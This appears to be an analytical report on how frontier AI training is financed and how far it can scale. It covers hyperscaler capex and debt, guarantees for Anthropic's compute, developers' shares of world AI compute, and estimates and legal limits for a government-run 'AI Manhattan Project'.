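Outside investors accept these guarantees because Google and the other large technology companies earn so much. But those companies now spend about as much as they earn. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had a combined operating cash flow (the cash their businesses bring in before investment) of a little under $600 billion in 2025. They plan $720–740 billion of capex for 2026, so their cash flow has to grow by about a quarter to cover it. Amazon has the largest gap, with operating cash flow of about $140 billion in 2025 and planned capex of $220 billion in 2026. Its free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) will be negative unless its operating cash flow grows by nearly 60%.

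Duprey (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $895 Billion AI Gamble Could Become Wall Street's Next Debt Nightmare* that the companies supplying Anthropic's compute are already burning cash to fulfil their contracts. The gap between spending and cash flow could widen in 2027, when Goldman Sachs expects hyperscaler capex to rise 58% to about $1.4 trillion, according to finanzen.net's *Tech-Aktien*. That forecast covers more companies than these four. If the four raised their capex by 58% and their cash flow grew 25% a year, they would need around $250 billion from other sources, before dividends and share buybacks.

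Much of that money would come from bonds. Semafor cites an estimate by The Kobeissi Letter, a market commentary, that AI companies issued half of all investment-grade bonds in 2026. Investors have not been eager to buy every issue. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold $25 billion of investment-grade bonds in June, and their price fell immediately.

Bonds are only part of what the companies owe. All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026) reports Moody's estimate that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle have about $2.8 trillion of AI-related leases, purchase commitments and guarantees off their balance sheets, up from $350 billion in 2023. That is nearly four years of capex for the four hyperscalers at the 2026 rate.

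In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected a hyperscaler to cut capex, up from 30% in October, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *美銀美林：基金經理人科技股配置寫20年最大降幅* (2026). Only 16% wanted companies to spend more on capex, while 42% wanted them to strengthen their balance sheets. The managers ranked an AI bubble as the biggest unlikely but severe risk to markets, followed by a credit event at a hyperscaler, according to CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*.

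The survey is better evidence of investors' mood than of what companies will do. Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment* reports that Bank of America titled its November 2025 results "Slow down, hyperscalers". The hyperscalers then raised their capex by more than half. They could still pay for that increase from cash flow, but they will need bond buyers for more of the next one, so investors' opinions will matter more.

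### Three ways the money could stop

Lenders could charge more or refuse to lend if they decide that default has become more likely. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent almost two months persuading banks to provide the senior loans for North Star, and had to agree to higher interest rates after some of them grew uneasy, according to a Wall Street Journal account in ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд*. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its suppliers depend on such financing, and that without it they might deliver capacity late, at a higher price or not at all.

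The guarantees could also exceed what the guarantors can pay. Broadcom's maximum exposure from Big Sky and North Star totals $72 billion, or about 16 months of free cash flow at the $13.7 billion it generated in its latest reported quarter. That is manageable, but when it launched Big Sky, Broadcom (2026) announced a plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and others through 2028. At Big Sky's price of nearly $35 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost close to $700 billion. If Broadcom backed 69% of that, as in North Star, its guarantees would approach $480 billion, or almost nine years of free cash flow, less whatever its customers had repaid by then.

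Bond traders reacted to this risk before Broadcom signed North Star. The cost of insuring Broadcom's debt against default rose by 0.28 percentage points in August, according to Asianet Newsable's *AVGO Stock Slips Nearly 3%*. Moody's has warned that the company's risk would rise if it did several such deals in a short time. Semafor compares the guarantors to Ambac and MBIA, insurers that backed more than $1 trillion of debt before 2008. When rating agencies downgraded the insurers, every bond they had insured lost its high rating too.

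Finally, the chips could lose value faster than the debt shrinks. A new generation that does the same work for much less money would lower the resale price of older chips, even if they still ran perfectly, and so weaken the collateral behind existing loans. KBRA's Andrew Giudici points out in UA.News that TPUs carry an extra risk, because fewer customers have software that runs on them than on Nvidia's chips, and a lender might struggle to find another tenant.

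### Railways and telecoms

Earlier investment booms show how large such spending can get before investors stop funding it. British railway investment peaked at around 6–7% of GDP in 1847, and US telecom companies spent a little over 1% of GDP on their networks in 2000. Both figures are approximate. The four hyperscalers' capex for 2026 equals about 2.4% of US GDP, though they spend some of it abroad. Goldman's $1.4 trillion for 2027 would be just over 4%. As a share of GDP, AI spending has passed that of the telecom boom and could still grow considerably before it matched that of the British railways.

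British railway shares peaked in 1845, but construction spending kept rising for two more years because companies had already begun their lines and could demand further instalments from shareholders. Anthropic's leases and the staged loans behind them could similarly keep purchases up for a year or two after investors lost interest. Telecoms spending fell faster, dropping by about half within a few years of the peak, and WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent customers money to buy their products, much as Broadcom does now, and lost billions when those customers failed.

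Britain kept its railways after the railway bust, and internet companies cheaply bought fibre left unused after the telecom bust. An AI bust would leave buildings and power connections that last for decades, but more than half of the money goes into servers that may be worth little after six years. Buyers would soon need new chips as well, so reviving AI spending would probably be harder than bringing the earlier networks back into use.

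### Is financing the limit?

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Its main evidence is that lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a plan Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion, and that they provided much of it before revenue took off. But about 70% of the debt closed after lenders could see the growth, though they may have started negotiating earlier. Broadcom announced Big Sky on 9 June, and Anthropic's revenue had already passed $47 billion a year by May. Anthropic is also the developer whose revenue covers its compute, so its case is weaker evidence of what lenders would do for OpenAI.

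Events since August mostly support the conclusion for the next year or two. North Star was almost twice the size of Big Sky, and investors agreed to provide about four times as much debt without Broadcom's backing. The share sale alone raised more than the roughly $70 billion that Anthropic has committed to pay for compute in the next 12 months. The higher rates on North Star and the jump in the price of insurance against a Broadcom default are signs of strain, but investors still provided the money, though at a higher cost.

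The plans for 2028 are much less secure, because they need either far larger guarantees or lenders who will accept the developers' own credit. An investment-grade rating would let Anthropic borrow from insurers and pension funds without a guarantor. Moody's, S&P and Fitch had not published ratings by late October, but investors expect BB, which is below investment grade, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). The company's high share price reassures lenders, but only free cash flow can repay them, as GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* points out. Anthropic would need several years of profits to earn a better rating on that basis, but Broadcom's plan ends in two years.

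## Moving a larger share of existing compute to frontier training

If lenders become more cautious, leading developers can still train larger models by using more of the chips that already exist. At constant utilisation, the size of a developer's largest training run depends on three things:

compute in the largest run = world AI compute × developer's share of it × share of the developer's compute that goes to the run

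Both shares are far below 100%. While they rise, frontier training can grow faster than the world's supply of compute.

### Who uses the world's AI compute

OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half, according to estimates that Epoch AI's Josh You published in May 2026. More detailed estimates followed in September, in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026):

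| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
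| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | Its known data centres |

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running, and OpenAI's share rises to 15%. The estimates of Google's and Meta's compute also fall, because they are based on chips bought, so the five developers' combined share rises only to about 47%.

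The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable of the large ones. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which would be 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all its chips were H100s, or 2.3 million if all were Nvidia's newer GB200s. Epoch AI based its estimate on the assumption that OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill gave almost the same result, 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

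For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on a memo to OpenAI's investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year or a mistake in the memo could explain the difference.

The estimate for Google DeepMind involves the most guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69% were running. It has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, which gives 1.58 million H100-equivalents. It is also debatable whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals should include the chips that cloud companies use to sell the two labs' models, and the choice could change either total by 10–25%.

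### How long the headroom lasts

OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. If developers keep growing faster than the world, their share follows a simple formula:

share after t years = starting share × (developers' growth ÷ world growth)ᵗ

You's example starts with two developers that together hold 20% of world compute, slightly more than he estimated for OpenAI and Anthropic. If their compute quadruples every year while world compute triples, their share doubles in about 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five.

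The world's compute may not keep tripling each year. Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022. But Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5x a year since 2024. If that continues, total capacity will soon grow at the same rate, because most chips in use will be recent ones.

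| World growth per year | Years to a 40% share | Years to 50% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3x | 3.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 3x | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 2.5x | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 2x | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

If world compute grows 2.5x a year, the headroom lasts about three years instead of five. It would last longer if the developers' growth slowed too. OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If it reaches twelve gigawatts, its power capacity will have grown 2.5x a year, and its compute perhaps 3.3x because newer chips do more per watt. If both developers' compute grew 3.3x a year while the world's grew 2.5x, they would again take about five years to reach 80%.

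A share of 80% is probably unrealistic. Much of the remaining compute runs smaller companies' models, open-weight models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. Meta earns too much from those systems to give up all the chips they run on, and long-term contracts commit a lot of cloud capacity. A limit of around 50% seems more plausible, and at 2.5x growth in world compute, the two developers would reach it in about two years.

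Taking a larger share also costs money. Chip rental prices had risen about 30% in 2026 by May, and You thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. That month, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. By October the arrangement had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Tom's Hardware, although either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The deal moved compute from one frontier developer to another, so it left the five developers' combined share unchanged. A government could order similar transfers on a larger scale.

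### Experiments take most of the research budget

The largest run also uses only a small share of its developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, of which $1.8 billion went to inference and $5 billion to research and development. Only about $0.5 billion of the research and development spending went to the final training runs of released models. The other $4.5 billion or so, two-thirds of the total compute bill, paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released.

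GPT-4.5 accounted for most of the $0.5 billion. Epoch AI assumed it trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, or 6% of OpenAI's compute spending that year. The total for research and development is less certain because it comes from investor documents that included a forecast for the last quarter of 2024 and spread some research costs over several years.

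Final training runs also took a minority of research compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models. These are shares of spending, and final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the computing operations performed is probably higher.

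Developers experiment so much because mistakes in a large run are expensive. They test ideas on small models and use only the best ideas in the final run. A developer could move compute from experiments to its largest run, but its algorithms would improve more slowly.

The research model of Whitfill and colleagues gives a rough estimate of this trade-off if λ/β is set to 1, which makes algorithmic efficiency eventually proportional to experimental compute. Suppose a developer raises final runs from 10% to 50% of its research compute. Its training compute immediately increases fivefold, but experiments fall from 90% to 50%, and its algorithms eventually become 44% less efficient than they would have been. The lasting gain is therefore 2.8x. OpenAI kept the share near 10%, so it may have considered experiments more valuable than this example assumes.

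The size of data centres is another limit, because training is easier when all the chips are in one place. At the end of 2025, the New Carlisle site held about 470,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents, or 40%. At 40% utilisation, a three-month run on the whole site would have used about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the training compute of Grok 4. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. If a developer's largest site grows at that rate while its total compute grows 4x a year, the share it can use for a single run will fall unless it spreads the run over several sites.

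### Reinforcement learning and inference

Final training runs now include reinforcement learning. After learning to predict text, a model attempts tasks such as coding problems and learns from how well its attempts score. Producing those attempts is inference, which uses less of a chip's theoretical speed than learning to predict text does. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15–35% for the text stage and much less for reinforcement learning. If the rates are 25% and 10%, each dollar moved to reinforcement learning buys 60% fewer operations, so a developer can spend more on a run while its training compute falls.

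GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training and, under pressure to release the model, probably did not take the time to scale up that stage further. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had learned how to scale up post-training.

OpenAI and Anthropic have divided their compute differently between research and paying customers:

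| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least 52% | At most 44% | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 27% | Tom's Hardware |

Anthropic's percentages leave out free access to Claude, and its research figures include internal use of its models. Its total compute spending grew 3.8x between the two periods, but its spending on research, training and internal use grew 4.9x because their share rose.

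Anthropic moved a larger share of its compute to frontier training even though it had too little to meet customer demand. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and earned $16.3 billion in revenue, or almost $7 for every dollar spent. Moving another $1 billion of compute from customers to training could therefore have cost it several billion dollars in revenue.

Newer chips ease this conflict because they are especially good at inference. On an Epoch AI index, Nvidia's GB300 can do eight times as much agent work as the older H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press article. But the index measures potential, and in a test with the model Kimi K3 the GB300 reached only about half of the predicted output. The step to Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, should bring a smaller gain of about 2.2x.

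Research also needs more inference now. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That pace cannot last long, because it would multiply usage by 4,096 in a year. But agents that write code and run experiments use chips that could otherwise train the next model, so devoting a large share of compute to research does not guarantee a larger final training run.

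### When the shares stop rising

Moving a larger share of compute to frontier training gives only a one-time gain. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic increase their combined share of world compute from 20% to 50%, and each raises its largest run from 6% to 20% of its own compute. Their largest runs would then be about eight times bigger. Frontier training compute has grown about 5x a year, compared with 2.5x for new supply. That gap doubles each year, so an eightfold gain would cover it for about three years.

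After that, frontier training compute could grow only as fast as the world's total compute. Progress would continue, because chips would keep improving and the total stock of compute would grow for some years even if capex stayed flat. But in Whitfill and colleagues' model, if growth in a developer's research compute fell from 4x to 2.5x a year, the time horizon of AI agents would take about 50% longer to double.

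Since 2024, capex has grown about 1.7x a year and new compute 2.5x, so each dollar has bought about 1.5x as much compute as the year before. At that rate, capex would have to grow 2.7x a year to keep compute growing 4x, or 3.1x if hardware improved by only 1.3x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capex growing 2.7x a year would reach $7.3 trillion in 2029, more than 5% of world output.

Capex roughly doubled in the past year. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 118% from a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Fitzgerald's count for the first four companies shows a rise of 84%. Even the higher figure, about 2.2x, falls short of 2.7x, and Goldman Sachs expects growth to slow to 58% in 2027. If each dollar also buys 1.5x as much compute, 58% growth in spending would make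 the supply of new compute about 2.4x as large.

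## What a national AI project could buy

If private developers run out of money or spare chips, a government could still pay for a larger training run. It does not have to earn a profit, and it can order suppliers to serve it first. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a US project could finish a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 if it took over most private AI chips and spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. That run would use about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and 400 times that of Grok 4. The paper does not predict or recommend such a project.

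### How Berg and Ho got their number

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, equivalent to $122 billion in 2025. NASA received about 0.8% at the peak of Apollo, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho assumed that a national AI project would receive the larger amount each year for three years. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) put both programmes at about 0.4% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. Their Apollo figure may be lower because the 0.8% covers all of NASA in its best-funded year. With $100 billion a year, an AI project could buy less than half as much as with $244 billion.

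The calculation multiplies seven factors:

| Factor | Value | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $244 billion | 0.8% of US GDP |
| Share spent on hardware | 0.8 | The rest covers non-hardware costs |
| Three years of purchases | 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 | Each dollar buys 1.3x as much as a year earlier |
| Price-performance | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar | An H100 in 16-bit arithmetic |
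| Length of the run | 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds | 100 days |
| Utilisation | 0.4 | The fraction of full speed that the run achieves |
| Number format | 2 | 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 16-bit |

The first four factors give the speed of all the chips together, equal to about 17 million H100s:

$244 billion × 0.8 × 3.99 × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s

The other three turn that speed into training compute:

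1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

A second estimate starts from Nvidia's sales instead of a budget. AI hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion in mid-2025, and on past trends US buyers would add around $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027 the country would have about 27 million H100-equivalents. Berg and Ho say that using all of them for 100 days would give about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the utilisation and number format from their first estimate, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁹, and reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would take a utilisation of about 65%. The error matters little because the lower total is close to their headline figure.

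The two estimates agree because Apollo's budget happened to match what US companies were going to spend on chips anyway. Even in 2025, the project would mostly have bought chips that would otherwise have gone to private companies. Its advantage would have come from using them all for one training run. Running every chip for 100 days uses 27% of the compute they could provide in a year, whereas GPT-4.5 took about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024.

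### The power estimate is probably too low

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They assumed that an eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, that cooling and other overheads add 10%, and that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. They then multiplied by the 40% utilisation, as if a chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed drew only 40% of its power, but chips waiting for data still draw a lot of power. Without the utilisation adjustment, the project needs 18.5 gigawatts.

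OpenAI's capacity figures support the higher estimate. If all the chips were GB200s, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 22 gigawatts, although later chips should need less power for the same compute.

This matters most if the project trains at a single site, which Berg and Ho chose as the hardest case. They expected 8.8 gigawatts of newly planned gas plants to open in 2027, enough for 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of 18.5. Alternatively, the project could expand the sites at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania with electricity from nearby plants. Reaching 7.4 gigawatts this way would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's, and reaching 18.5 would take 10% or 29%. Spreading the run over several sites would avoid much of the problem. Berg and Ho put the cost of 7.4 gigawatts of gas plants at about $8 billion, which would not be an obstacle,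 but building them takes time.

### The same budget in late 2026

The five hyperscalers spent $230 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, nearly as much as an Apollo-sized project would spend in a year. At that rate, they would spend more than $900 billion a year, or about 3% of US GDP. A national project would need almost four times Apollo's peak share of GDP to match that.

If the project spent $250 billion a year from 2027 through 2029, it would own 20 to 32 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. The high figure assumes a 2027 price of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt for a site full of GB200s. The low figure assumes $50,000, the cost per H100-equivalent at Amazon's New Carlisle site. Both assume that each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year as the year before. A 100-day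 run on all of this hardware would use 1.4 to 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

That much compute would have put the project about two years ahead of private developers in 2025, but it might leave the project behind them by the end of 2029. By then, the largest private training run would reach 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP if growth from Grok 4 were 4x a year, or 6.5 × 10²⁹ if it were 5x. The project's own purchases would give it the lead only if private growth slowed, as it does in most baseline projections.

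An extra $250 billion would raise total spending from $1 trillion to $1.25 trillion a year. At the 1.7x annual growth of recent years, hyperscalers' spending would rise by that much in five months without government funding. If chip factories were already at full capacity, part of the extra money would only raise prices.

### What a government could still add

Pooling chips would help a national project more than its budget would. Berg and Ho estimated that combining US compute in one organisation would multiply the compute behind the largest project by 4 to 5, even if the share going to a single training run stayed the same. They thought this would bring progress forward by about a year. The gain looks slightly smaller on Epoch AI's later figures. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute together had 6.1 million H100-equivalents, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. If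 training compute grows 5x a year, a 3.5-fold increase equals about nine months of growth.

The project could get more compute by also taking the chips that serve customers, but this would interrupt the companies' services. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn revenue at a rate of $131 billion a year, so a 100-day run would cost them about $36 billion in revenue, and some customers might not come back. A government could afford to compensate them for the lost revenue, but it would be harder to compensate the businesses that rely on their models.

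A government can also accept losses that investors would not. If hardware lasts six years and margins match Anthropic's, a private owner needs about $110 billion of revenue a year to justify $250 billion of capex. A national project needs no revenue, so it could use all its chips for research and training. It could also keep buying after private investors had stopped. If it spent the same share of GDP as the Apollo program, it would replace about a third of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026, which would soften a slump but not prevent it.

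Faster permits are a weaker reason for a national project, because Congress could give them to everyone. Senate negotiators from both parties presented a permitting bill on 30 September 2026. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reports that the bill would limit full environmental reviews to two years and set a 150-day window for lawsuits. Private data centres would benefit too. A three-year crash project would still need exemptions that the bill doesn't offer, because even a two-year review would be too slow.

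### Priority ratings and their limits

The project's main legal tool would be the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the President require companies to accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. Title III offers loans, guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production, and Title VII allows voluntary agreements with industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

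"DX" is the highest priority rating the government attaches to an order. The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional explains that a DX rating for AI would put the government first in line for every Nvidia chip, the chips already in American cloud data centres, and equipment such as electrical transformers. The Manhattan Project had a similar rating, AAA.

A priority rating lets the government buy first, but not seize property. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Berg and Ho therefore seem to be wrong that the Act could be used to requisition power plants. The project could still demand electricity ahead of other customers, because energy counts as a strategic and critical material under Title I (Congressional Research Service testimony, 2025). Forcing OpenAI and Anthropic to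 merge, or to hand over their models, would probably need a new law.

Before controlling the civilian supply of a material, the President also has to find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that meeting the government's needs would otherwise seriously disrupt the civilian market. AI chips might well qualify, because their rental prices were already rising in 2026 and an order for millions of them would disrupt the civilian market.

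The Act provides very little money. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for it since the 2020 fiscal year. The Pentagon requested $30.4 billion for 2027, about an eighth of an Apollo-sized yearly budget, to spend on things like chemicals, minerals and missiles. The Act's fund can carry over only $750 million of uncommitted money from one year to the next, and Title III purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single shortage normally need an act of Congress. A national project would therefore need its own appropriation, probably renewed every year.

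The Act also keeps expiring. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and the stopgap funding law printed in the Congressional Record (2026) extends it only to 11 December 2026. The same law bars agencies from using its money to start projects that had no funding in 2026.

In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a five-year extension that would allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would limit control over civilian supplies to one year plus 180 days, half the length of the project Berg and Ho imagined. If either proposal passed, a President could still declare an emergency but would find it harder to maintain long-term control of chip supplies.

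Recent administrations have mostly used the Act to pay companies rather than command them. Trump invoked it on 22 October 2026 to fund oil production, refining and pipelines, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. That could make it easier to justify using the Act for data centre power.

### Why some people expect a national project

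Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the United States and China to race to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. He thought the chip cluster needed to train it would be the hardest part for a rival to copy. The finished model and the training methods would be easy to steal, so they would become national security secrets. He predicted that the US government would run some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. Berg and Ho later found that a data centre of the size expected in about 2028 could train a model ten times larger than he had estimated.

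In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal its top recommendation. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as humans at every mental task. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI supplies a DX rating.

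Hyperdimensional objected that the commission hardly justified the idea, which seemed to appear nowhere else in its 800-page report. The commission also didn't explain who would lead the project, whose technical approach it would follow, or whether the companies' many foreign employees could work on it, and these questions remain unanswered. Companies are now spending far more than $100 billion, which weakens Hyperdimensional's doubt that anyone would need clusters that expensive.

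Aschenbrenner's argument depends on how much the decisive training run costs. If it costs trillions, only governments may be able to pay for it, and they would have time to take control of the chips. But if private companies can afford it, the capability may exist in several places before any government acts. A government that mainly wants security or influence could also take a cheaper route than buying chips, by protecting the companies' networks in return for a say in their decisions.

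### Reasons a project might fail or do harm

The AI companies already have researchers, chips and customers. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major communications technology has led to calls for central management or even public ownership. At current spending, supporters of government control have to show what it would add. Their best reply is that a national project, unlike private funding, would not depend on investors' confidence.

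A war over Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, is one of the likelier reasons for a government to start a project, but it would also cut off the supply of new chips. Berg and Ho acknowledge this but reply that a war would increase the incentive to push the project hard. The government could still pool the chips already in the country, which would become more valuable. But the project could no longer grow or replace its chips as they aged.

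Time is another limit that money cannot remove. A large run has to wait for smaller test runs, and even after such tests, GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than expected. A project that moved from Grok 4's size to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in roughly tenfold steps would need two intermediate runs. At 100 days each, those two and the final run would take most of a year, not counting time to study the results. Developers have not disclosed the size of their 2026 models, so they may already have done some of this work.

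Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, formerly the Pentagon's AI chief, worry more about what would happen if the project succeeded. They argue that a secret military programme would concentrate power and make the public distrust AI, as fear of nuclear weapons turned people against nuclear energy. It could also start a race that China might win, because China is better than America at building infrastructure and adds about five times as much power generation each year. They favour an open, civilian programme modelled on Apollo, which would fund education, safety research, energy and data as well as AI.

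China's strength in construction is a good reason not to assume the United States would win, though limits on chip imports still hold China back. The point about concentrated power is less one-sided. A handful of companies already control most frontier training, and a government project would at least answer to elected officials, but it would also remove the competition between those companies. The Apollo model avoids some of these dangers, but it would buy less training compute for the same money because it spreads the budget over many goals.

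### What US officials have said

The Department of Energy repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project in 2025, but in 2026 the administration mainly discussed owning shares in AI companies and overseeing them. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that Trump said in June the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that when TIME later asked him about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might" and pointed to the government's purchase of 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5%. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, that would be worth $70 billion, more than the company's compute spending for 2026. But the plan was meant to share AI's gains with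 the public, and OpenAI would receive no money for chips if it donated the shares.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, opposed both nationalisation and partial ownership. When asked in September about government stakes, he said "I hope not", according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He also warned against leaving too much power with a few AI executives.

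On 29 September Trump promised to "never stifle" AI and described a race with China in which there is no second place, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). A president who sees AI this way could use the race to justify a national project, but Trump also said the country was already "leading by a lot".

Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", announced in October and led by the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, is responsible for coordinating policy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Michael is one of its vice chairs. In November Attorney General Todd Blanche said that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators", according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super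 Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, so from January any large project would need their votes as well as Trump's support.

By early December the government was still treating private companies as the builders of AI. At a meeting with the Force, AI companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They want an independent committee to first meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). These arrangements could tell officials more about private training runs, but they provide no funding for them.

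## Public money already committed to AI computing

Governments already spend money on AI computing, but far less than they would in a crash programme. Most of the money buys computing time for scientists, small companies and public offices. Much of what governments have announced still needs a vote, a contract or a private investor.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, and the Department of Energy leads most of the work. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the mission (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The money covers research awards, datasets and facilities from more than 15 agencies, so only part of it can pay for chips. According to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026), the Defense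 Department expects to contribute over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion the year after, and the National Science Foundation is putting more than $400 million into test beds.

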